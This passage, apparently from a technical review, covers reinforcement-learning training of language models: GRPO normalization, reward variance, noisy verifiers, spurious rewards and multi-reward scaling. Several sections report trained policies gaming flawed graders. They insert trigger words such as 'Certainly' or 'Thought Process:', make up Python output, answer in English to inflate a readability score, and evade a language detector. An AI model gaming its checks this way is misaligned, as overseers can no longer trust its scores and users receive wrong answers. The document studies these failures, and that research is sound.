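| AlpacaEval, general requests (wins against a fixed opponent) | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing (wins against a fixed opponent) | 61.1% | 68.1% |
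| Competition mathematics (right answers) | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Competition mathematics (at least one right in 128) | 53.4% | 53.4% |

The first two tests used the reward model, and the others used the verifier. Leaving out the division helped with the reward model's noisy scores but made no real difference with the verifier's exact marks. The second result weakens the original argument for Dr. GRPO, which was about pass/fail marks, because GRPO's weighting of nearly uniform groups had no visible effect on accuracy here. One experiment with one mathematics model isn't conclusive, however, and the FrozenLake result shows that whether to divide can matter even when rewards are pass/fail.

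Wang and colleagues derive a similar conclusion mathematically. They split the reward into a true score for the attempt and random noise with variance σ², and prove that with the division, the average squared error in the update from K attempts is at least

(1/K) × (σ² / V) × S

V is the reward variance, and S is the average squared length of ∇ log π(y), the direction that makes attempt y more likely. For a fixed amount of noise, halving V doubles this minimum error. If the noise variance σ² is 0.01, σ²/V is 0.1 when V is 0.1 and 0.5 when V is 0.02.

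However, the minimum can't grow without limit, because V includes the noise. σ²/V is therefore the share of the reward variance that is noise, which is at most 1. If there is no noise, the minimum is 0 and the formula gives no reason to avoid the division, which fits the results with the exact verifier. It makes sense to leave the division out for a noisy reward model, but for an exact verifier the learning rate may matter more.

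### Agents that stop responding to the task

*RAGEN-2* is mainly about agents that act over several turns, where low reward variance may do more than waste attempts. Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on four tasks from a collection that some of them had built for RAGEN, an earlier study from 2025:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. It earns 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 for each action.
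- FrozenLake, with 1 point for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.
- MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics questions that the agent can try repeatedly, with the reward halving after each wrong answer.
- Countdown, in which the agent combines given numbers to reach a target.

They mostly trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for up to 400 updates. Each update used 128 attempts, 16 at each of eight tasks.

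During training, the agents' written reasoning often stopped depending on the task. An agent might vary its wording but write much the same plan for every Sokoban puzzle, wherever the boxes were. Wang and colleagues call this *template collapse*. Because the wording remains varied, template collapse doesn't produce the usual warning sign, a fall in *entropy* (how varied the policy's output is for one task).

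They measured it with a guessing test:

1. Take a piece of reasoning from the current batch.
2. Calculate how likely the model would have been to write it for each task in the batch.
3. Guess that it belongs to the task with the highest probability, and check.

If the reasoning fits its own task better than the others, most guesses about which task it came from are right. With 64 tasks and fully collapsed reasoning, only one guess in 64 would be right. In the experiments, this kind of measure fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, the best version of the measure correlated with success at +0.39, while entropy had a slightly negative correlation. Because +0.39 is only moderate, the measure is better as an early warning than as a forecast of how well an agent will do.

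#### Why low variance might cause it

Wang and colleagues start their explanation with a limit on the reward-driven part of the update, which is at most a constant times the square root of the reward variance. This resembles the result of Razin and colleagues that learning is slow when the variance is low. Training also includes a KL penalty and a small entropy bonus, neither of which depends on the rewards. When Wang and colleagues sorted tasks into six groups by reward variance, the reward-driven part grew with the variance, while the part from the penalty and bonus stayed the same. On low-variance tasks, the penalty and bonus therefore make up most of the update, and they don't teach the agent to treat one puzzle differently from another.

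The argument is more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the original model, whose reasoning presumably depended on the task. *RAGEN-2* proves in an appendix that if a policy is close enough to the original model, its reasoning depends on the task about as much as the original's did.

#### Keeping the tasks with the most variance

*RAGEN-2* addresses this by ranking the tasks in each batch by reward variance and keeping the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90 percent of the total variance. If eight tasks have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the filter keeps only the first two, because their variances add up to 9 out of a total of 10. In one set of Sokoban runs, it kept an average of 3.2 tasks out of eight.

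The filter needs no extra attempts, unlike DAPO's resampling. In the Sokoban tests, each update took 26 to 41 percent less time because it used fewer attempts. The table gives the highest success rate during training, without and with the filter.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
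| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |

Without the filter, DAPO averaged 67.4 percent across the four tasks and GRPO averaged 67.5, so DAPO's advantage in mathematics training didn't carry over to this mix of tasks. Across the algorithms, models and types of input in the main comparison, the filter lowered the success rate in 8 of 40 cases, usually by less than one percentage point. The largest gains were on FrozenLake with a model that can read images, whose success rate rose from 19.5 to 79.0 percent when it saw the game as pictures.

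The Sokoban gains are less certain than they look. The unfiltered success rate for what seems to be the same setup is 12.9 percent in one comparison, 15.6 in another and 17 in a third, so results vary between runs or with small changes in the settings. The unfiltered setup was also weak, since spreading the 128 attempts over 128 puzzles, with one attempt each and no filter, gave 23.6 percent. With the filter, eight puzzles with 16 attempts each only matched that rate, while 32 puzzles with four attempts each reached 27.4 percent.

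Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether variance was responsible. They sorted the Sokoban tasks in each batch into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate agent on each quarter. From the highest variance to the lowest, the agents reached 21.1, 19.5, 10.7 and 11.0 percent. The agents trained on the upper two quarters did much better than the other two, but the slight rise at the end doesn't fit the steady decline that the paper describes. In another test, the researchers kept all the tasks but used only the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards for each one. This reached 16.8 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for selecting whole tasks and 12.9 percent for no filter, so selecting tasks whose rewards already varied widely worked better than increasing the variance by dropping attempts.

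Results from a different set of Sokoban runs don't fit so well. Training on the half of the tasks with the most variance reached a success rate of 44 percent, compared with 29 percent for the half with the least variance and 17 percent for all the tasks. At some point during the run on all the tasks, the success rate fell below 1 percent, a collapse that both filtered runs avoided. Since even the low-variance half did better than the full set, either some of the benefit of filtering comes from something other than high variance, or the results are too noisy to compare.

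### When high variance is only luck

The filter favors puzzles with high reward variance, but that variance can come from chance rather than from some choices being better than others. A puzzle decided by a coin flip has a variance of 0.25, all of it noise. The filter would rank it above a puzzle that the agent solves 20 percent of the time, with success depending entirely on its plan, because the second puzzle's variance is only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This is why, in the FrozenLake tests described earlier, the filter's advantage disappeared once the ice was random enough.

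The filter can also fail when there is little randomness. In one FrozenLake test with GRPO, it lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points, even though only 2 percent of moves in the standard version of the game go wrong by chance. Wang and colleagues think the tasks' reward variances were so similar that the filter discarded useful tasks almost at random. They suggest checking a batch beforehand by dividing the standard deviation of these variances by their mean. This ratio was 0.33 in the FrozenLake test, and 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban tests where the filter helped.

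Three tests are limited evidence for a rule, and the ratio doesn't show whether differences in reward come from luck. A batch with four puzzles decided by a coin flip and four that the agent always fails would have a ratio of 1, much closer to the Sokoban tests than to FrozenLake. To separate the effect of the agent's choices from luck, a trainer would have to repeat the same choices several times and check whether the reward stayed the same, which requires more attempts.

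## Graders that make mistakes

Like luck in a game, a grader can add noise to the reward, by failing a right answer or passing a wrong one. Random errors usually slow learning without changing what the policy learns, but if the errors depend on what an answer contains, the policy can learn to cause them.

### Errors that fall at random

Suppose a verifier passes a fraction a of wrong answers and fails a fraction b of right ones, and nothing else about an answer affects its chance of a wrong mark. A wrong answer then earns a on average, and a right one earns 1 − b. If r is the true mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong), one formula covers both:

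average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

A policy that is right with probability p therefore receives an average reward of a + (1 − a − b)p. If a + b is below 1, a better policy receives more reward on average. If a + b is exactly 1, every policy receives the same average reward, and if it is above 1, a worse policy receives more. Subtracting a baseline removes the constant a but leaves the factor 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's J.

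Suppose a grader passes 10 percent of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20 percent of right ones (b = 0.2), and the policy is right half the time. The gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The grader passes 45 percent of all answers, so the reward variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, almost the same as the 0.25 with a perfect verifier. The number of attempts needed for an equally clear update is proportional to the variance and inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so this grader requires (0.2475/0.25)/0.7², or about 2.02, times as many attempts as a perfect verifier.

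If the verifier makes only one kind of error, the number of extra attempts needed depends heavily on how often the policy is right (p). False passes alone (b = 0) multiply the number of attempts needed by 1 + a/((1 − a)p). False failures alone (a = 0) multiply it by 1 + b/((1 − b)(1 − p)). The table gives both multipliers for an error rate of 20 percent.

| Policy's success rate | 20% of wrong answers pass | 20% of right answers fail |
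|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 times as many attempts | 1.25 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 1.25 | 26 |

On a problem that the policy solves 1 percent of the time, a 20 percent rate of false passes produces about 20 undeserved passes for every right answer. False failures do little harm on such a problem if the verifier never passes a wrong answer (a = 0), because a pass still proves that the answer is right. Even if that verifier failed half of all right answers, the policy would need only about twice as many attempts on a very hard problem as it would with a perfect verifier, or three times as many at a 50 percent success rate. But if the policy is nearly always right, most of the answers marked as failures are right.

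Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a simplified model of GRPO training from the same factor. The share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and grows towards 100 percent if J is negative. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed but not the direction. As long as J stays positive, noise therefore affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, though the difference in speed can be large. Near the end of training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² without false failures, where t is the training time, but only 1/t with them. Reaching 0.1 percent would therefore take about 3 times as long as reaching 1 percent without false failures, and 10 times as long with them.

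Grader errors can also leave real training with a worse final policy. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a KL penalty changes the model's prediction. The policy then settles where the effect of the rewards balances the penalty for moving away from the original model. That point depends on J, so training for longer may not make up for the noise.

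### Correcting the rewards

Researchers worked on this problem before they trained language models this way. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replaced each observed reward with one that has the right average. For pass/fail marks, the replacements are

pass: (1 − a)/(1 − a − b)

fail: −a/(1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the correction makes a pass worth 1.29 and a failure −0.14, so right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. The noise remains because the correction scales up the errors along with the signal. The paper's upper limit on the number of samples an agent needs grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a − b)², which is 2.04 here and close to the result of the direct calculation.

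They tested the method on CartPole, a task in which an agent earns a point for every step that it keeps a pole upright, up to 200. They turned some of the points into losses. At a noise level of 0.7 on their scale, DQN averaged 17 points without the correction and 186 with it. The correction matters a great deal in this kind of task because a constant error in the reward for each step adds up over longer attempts. If more than half of the points become losses, the average reward per step is negative, and the best policy is to drop the pole at once.

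The method also worked when the agent estimated the error rates itself, by taking a majority vote over repeated rewards for the same action. Results on Atari games were uneven. At a noise level of 0.3, PPO with estimated error rates scored 81 percent higher on average over five games, but its score on *Seaquest* fell from 409 to 262.

GRPO would cancel this correction, because the correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, and GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. According to Gupta and Joshi, newer methods apply their corrections after that step. One of these methods, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), needs only the rate of false failures. When the verifier rejected right answers in certain formats, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2, but with real verifiers the gain was 1.2 to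 2.8 points. Some of the gain may come from a change in step size. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, regard the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

### Flipping marks on purpose

To measure how grading errors affect learning, researchers start with an accurate verifier, corrupt its marks during training, and then score the trained policy with the uncorrupted verifier. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Lv and colleagues, whose 2025 experiment Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, and Egashira and colleagues trained two smaller models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

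| Model and task | Errors in training | Score with correct marks | Score with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | J = 0.3, mostly false failures | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | J = 0.3, mostly false passes | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Marks flipped on 40% of questions | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | Marks flipped in 30% of groups | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, sums | 50% of wrong answers pass | 85.6 | 82.2 |
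| Qwen3-1.7B, sums | 50% of right answers fail | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| OLMo3-7B, sums | 50% of wrong answers pass | 93.5 | 87.4 |
| OLMo3-7B, sums | 50% of right answers fail | 93.5 | 80.0 |

Most of these losses are small given the number of errors. Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8 percent, so it kept about 95 percent of its improvement even though J was only 0.2. When Lv and colleagues flipped the marks on half the questions, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts. Rad and colleagues likewise found that accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

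Whether false passes or false failures do more harm seems to depend on how good the policy is. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the Qwen2.5-3B results that false passes do more harm when J is the same. But that model solved only about a fifth of its problems even after training with correct marks, and by the calculation above, false passes are also more harmful at such success rates. OLMo3-7B, which ended up solving most of its sums, lost twice as much from false failures as from false passes. Qwen3-1.7B doesn't fit this pattern, though its two scores are only 2 points apart. Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates but decided that their design couldn't separate the two effects.

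How the errors fall within a group also matters. In the Qwen3 8B experiment, flipping every mark in 10 percent of groups left the final score at 88.3, compared with 88.4 with correct marks. Flipping the marks of 10 percent of attempts individually lowered it to 86.3, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the individual flips were tested in only two runs.

Flipping every mark in a group reverses its advantages, so if 10 percent of groups are flipped, the average update keeps its direction and shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 of its size. Flipping a group in which every answer is right has no effect, because the marks are still all the same. Flipping marks individually can make the marks in such a group differ. If one of eight right answers is marked wrong, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65, and at a flip rate of 10 percent, 57 percent of groups with eight right answers end up with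 mixed marks. That probably explains much of the gap, since nearly all the answers in most groups are right once a policy scores close to 90 percent.

Not every model tolerates random errors this well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the marks, even though J was still 0.4. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, that study trained with a KL penalty and without *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the damage may have come from the training setup.

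### Errors the policy can learn to cause

The formula for random errors assumes that a and b stay fixed while the policy changes. Suppose a verifier passes any answer containing a certain phrase but otherwise grades correctly, and that the phrase appears in 2 percent of answers, whether they are right or wrong. At first only 2 percent of wrong answers pass, so J is 0.98 and the verifier looks excellent. But if the policy is right half the time, answers without the phrase pass only half the time, while answers with it always pass. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, which is a form of reward hacking. As the phrase spreads, a rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0.

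Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with flaws of this kind and trained the same two models on them for 500 steps.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Fails right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |

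When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of an otherwise sensible solution. Soon nearly every attempt passed, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from, so accuracy stopped rising. When the word was "python", the policy wrote Python code that it had no way to run and made up the output. This replaced the working that had led to right answers, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

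To test this explanation, they trained OLMo3-7B with dozens of three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases that usually accompanied wrong answers led to collapse. With one of these, "reason step by", which came from the instructions, the policy learned to repeat the instructions without solving anything. Phrases that accompanied right answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers did no harm, because the policy stopped producing them before it could gain reward from them.

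The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, it accepted fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides, yet the policy ended up worse. Some randomness in the flaw helped. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, so that a right answer earned twice as much reward on average, the policy stopped exploiting the flaw and learned almost normally.

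False failures that depended on an answer's content did much less damage, because the policy can avoid them by answering differently. In the most extreme test, the verifier failed every answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. If the verifier fails every answer on a subject, the policy can't avoid the failures and learns nothing about that subject.

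Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten mostly removed the plateaus. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier on every other step. In most cases the policy still kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

These flaws were artificial, but policies have also learned to exploit similar ones in real graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with a promising opening. After training, 94 percent of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, on the MATH problems, 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly to empty answers. Retraining the judge on the tricks that had worked against it prevented the collapses, but a new search found other tricks that worked up to 31 percent of the time.

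Some flaws in real graders are harmless. A policy trained on programming problems with incomplete tests had a training reward 8.4 points too high, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the share of undeserved passes did not grow over 800 steps. The policy apparently never found a reliable way to write incorrect programs that passed the tests.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

A reward decided by a coin flip is the extreme case of random error. Right and wrong answers pass equally often, so a + b = 1, J is zero and the policy should learn nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that some models improved anyway. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct marks.

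The result often did not hold for other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

#### Clipping and old habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. Once a token's probability has risen by about 20 percent since the attempts were sampled, GRPO usually stops raising it but still lowers it when the advantage is negative. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never applies. Without clipping, the effects of random advantages would cancel on average. Clipping restrains rare tokens more than common ones, so the policy drifts towards outputs that were already likely.

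Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in Python-like code without running it, and on these problems its answers are more likely to be correct when it does. This code reasoning appeared in 65 percent of answers before training on uninformative rewards and in more than 90 percent afterwards. On this account, the rewards only made the model use an existing method more often and taught it nothing new.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping is too weak to provide a learning signal by itself and mainly makes the policy's output less varied. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. The coding habit can't be the full explanation either, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle even though that model almost never reasoned in code.

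#### Questions the model had already seen

The model may also have seen the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

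On newly generated calculations, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B can't have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it doesn't show what caused the gains on MATH-500. Writing code without running it worked very badly for arithmetic in the "python" experiment, so strengthening that habit might not have helped on these calculations even if it did help on MATH-500.

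Some of the reported gain may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and argued that the papers' scores were too low. If a model knows the mathematics but gives its answers in the wrong format, training that only fixes the format would seem to improve its mathematics.

#### Where the dispute stands

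*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) examines the role of the starting model and the prompt. It trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, with random rewards. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem produced sharply different results from using the strings alone. Two versions of the model also changed by different amounts when trained on identical attempts and rewards. The paper's proposed explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, and some random updates then happen to strengthen it.

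Gupta and Joshi, also writing in October 2026, consider the question open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But the studies agree that a model's existing tendencies can outweigh what J predicts, and that a test older than the model can make almost any reward look useful. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several model families and comparing them with a run that uses random rewards. Few studies of noisy verifiers have tested several families, and 44 of the 46 in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

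## Adding rewards that differ in variance

Noise in one reward can also obscure the signal from another. Many training runs use several rewards. A translation model might be scored on accuracy and readability, and a mathematics model might get one point for a right answer and another for a short one. Designers usually add the scores for each attempt and train on the total. The reward that varies most between attempts then has the most influence on the policy, even if another reward matters more to the designer.

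### How one reward comes to dominate a sum

Suppose a model gets two independent rewards, a narrow one with a standard deviation of 1 and a wide one with a standard deviation of 5. Their variances add, so the total has a variance of 26 and a standard deviation of 5.1. One attempt scores two standard deviations above average on the narrow reward and half a standard deviation below average on the wide one. Its total is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 relative to the mean, which GRPO divides by 5.1 to get an advantage of −0.10. Training therefore makes the attempt slightly less likely, even though it was far above average on one reward and only a little below average on the other.

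Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a general rule for large groups of attempts. The correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the covariances between reward i and the other rewards. If the rewards are independent, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ, which in the example is 0.20 for the narrow reward and 0.98 for the wide one.

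Their method, Multi-Objective GRPO (MO-GRPO), subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by that reward's own standard deviation before adding the results. Two independent rewards then each have a correlation of 1/√2 (about 0.71) with the advantage, and the attempt above gets 2 − 0.5 = +1.5. The units of a reward also stop mattering. Writing a readability score as a percentage instead of a fraction multiplies its standard deviation by 100, which would give it more weight under GRPO but has no effect under MO-GRPO.

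Equal influence is less useful when the rewards conflict. If two rewards have a correlation of ρ, each one's correlation with the MO-GRPO advantage is √((1 + ρ)/2). This correlation is 0.32 when ρ is −0.8 and approaches 0 as ρ approaches −1, because the two scaled rewards cancel.

Ichihara and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a small Qwen model to follow instructions using two rewards. One came from a reward model that tends to give long answers higher scores, and the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the starting model the best outcome when two important rewards conflict, but it also means that training changed very little.

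### When the extra variance is noise

A reward can correlate highly with the advantage without the policy learning much from it, because noise also adds to the reward's variance. The first experiment in *MO-GRPO* shows this. An agent repeatedly chose among 50 options, each with a fixed value unknown to the agent. Each choice gave three rewards, which were the option's value plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, 1 or 0.1. The middle reward also had a tenth of the noisiest reward subtracted from it. In runs of 5,000 steps with five random seeds and groups of eight, MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

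All three rewards favour the same arms on average, so the goals didn't conflict. The noisiest reward made good arms hard to identify under GRPO. For two arms whose values differ by 1, the average totals differ by 2.9, but the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 9.1. With MO-GRPO's scaling at the start of training, the gap is about 1.6 and the standard deviation about 0.7. The number of attempts needed to tell the arms apart grows with the square of the ratio of noise to gap, so the plain sum needs about 50 times as many as the scaled one.

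But the least noisy reward alone has a gap of 1 and noise of 0.1, so it would need about one-twentieth as many attempts as MO-GRPO. Equal weights are much better than the plain sum here but still far from the best weights, which would be close to zero for the noisiest reward.

### Translations that stopped being translations

In the main experiments in *MO-GRPO*, three small language models learned to translate English into Japanese using two rewards with different goals. BLEURT, a learned metric, scores translation quality, and jReadability scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. The readability scores varied more. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including how often another language model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's.

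| Training | Translation quality | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO greatly improved readability but made the translations worse. In one case, the trained model was asked for easily readable Japanese and wrote a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for translation quality. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and writing in English avoids all of them. Dr. GRPO, which also trained on the sum of the two rewards, had a milder version of the same problem.

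The preference figures need some caution because Ichihara and colleagues used no human judges. With a Qwen model, MO-GRPO left translation quality at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the new translations 88.8 percent of the time. Its preferences must have depended mostly on something that neither reward measured.

Besides its high variance, the readability score had a flaw, and the variance gave the policy a strong incentive to exploit it. Translation into Chinese makes it possible to separate the two problems. The untrained Llama model failed to write Chinese 14.7 percent of the time. Training with a different readability score raised this to 68.7 percent under GRPO but lowered it to 5.6 percent under MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, the rate under GRPO dropped to 1.2 percent. GPT-4o-mini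 then preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for MO-GRPO, so repairing the reward closed most of the gap between the two methods.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried scaling each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured once on older translation data. This prevented the reward hacking too and worked almost as well, so scaling within each group wasn't essential either. But the right values differ between kinds of text, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that poorly matched values can make learning unstable.

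### Variance between pass/fail rewards

Two rewards can have different variances even if both are always 0 or 1. A pass/fail reward that the policy earns with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If half the answers are short enough and 5 percent are correct, the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.50 and the correctness reward has one of 0.22. If the rewards are independent, GRPO's advantage, computed from their sum, has a correlation of 0.92 with the length reward and 0.40 with the correctness reward.

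*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem with summing rewards. (This NVIDIA group is not the one that proposed Dr. GRPO.) Suppose each group has two attempts, and each attempt faces two pass/fail tests. The totals are 0 and 1 in one group, and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, so the advantages are −1 and +1 in both groups. Passing both tests therefore earns no more than passing one.

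Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), scales each reward separately within the group, as MO-GRPO does. The advantages become −1 and +1 when the attempts differ on one test, and −2 and +2 when they differ on both. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, so adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

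*GDPO* also counts the different sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces many more than GRPO, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. One of the paper's examples is also wrong. In it, three attempts each have a total reward of 1. Two pass only one test, and the third passes only the other. The paper says GDPO gives nonzero advantages here, but each attempt's two scaled rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero, as in GRPO.

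#### Calling tools

The experiments are better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, using groups of four attempts. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
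| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Leaving out the division had helped with a noisy reward model, but here it made format compliance much worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A more specific explanation is that, without the division, a group whose correctness scores differ by several points produces a much larger update than a group that differs only in format, so the format reward has little effect on the batch as a whole.

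GDPO's gain was smaller on a model with 3 billion weights, where correct formatting rose from 81.64 to 82.23 percent. On the smaller model, GDPO was more successful than GRPO on average, but the number of steps it needed to learn the format varied more between runs.

#### Keeping answers short

Liu and colleagues then trained models on competition mathematics with two pass/fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first and then recovered. Under GRPO, correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply. Under GDPO, correctness kept improving and the longest answers kept getting shorter.

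The separate scaling probably explains the difference in the longest answers. Once nearly every answer is short enough, the length reward has almost no variance, so it has little effect on GRPO's total. In a group of 16, one overlong answer gets −3.9 for its length alone before GDPO rescales the batch.

The next table shows accuracy on AIME, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets.

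| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO every time, but neither matched the accuracy of the untrained models. On the smallest model, GDPO came very close with much shorter answers, which may be worth the small loss in accuracy. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy fell by almost 7 points under GDPO. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B did become more accurate on easier problems. On AMC, another competition, its accuracy rose from 62.0 percent to 64.5 under GRPO and 69.0 under GDPO.

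### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

One way to try to recover accuracy is to give the length reward less weight. Liu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many AIME answers exceeded the length limit, and the number clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that a model tends to optimize the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

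A small calculation shows why the weight might matter so little until it is quite low. On a hypothetical hard problem, long answers are right 40 percent of the time and short answers 5 percent. The table gives the average total reward for each kind of answer.

| Reward for a short answer | Short answers earn | Long answers earn |
|---|---|---|
| 1, right or wrong | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.5, right or wrong | 0.55 | 0.40 |
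| 0.25, right or wrong | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1, only if right | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With a weight of 1 or 0.5, the policy earns more by giving short answers that are nearly always wrong. The weight makes a difference only once it falls below the accuracy gained by writing more, which is 35 percentage points here. (GDPO applies its weights after scaling, so its exact thresholds differ.)

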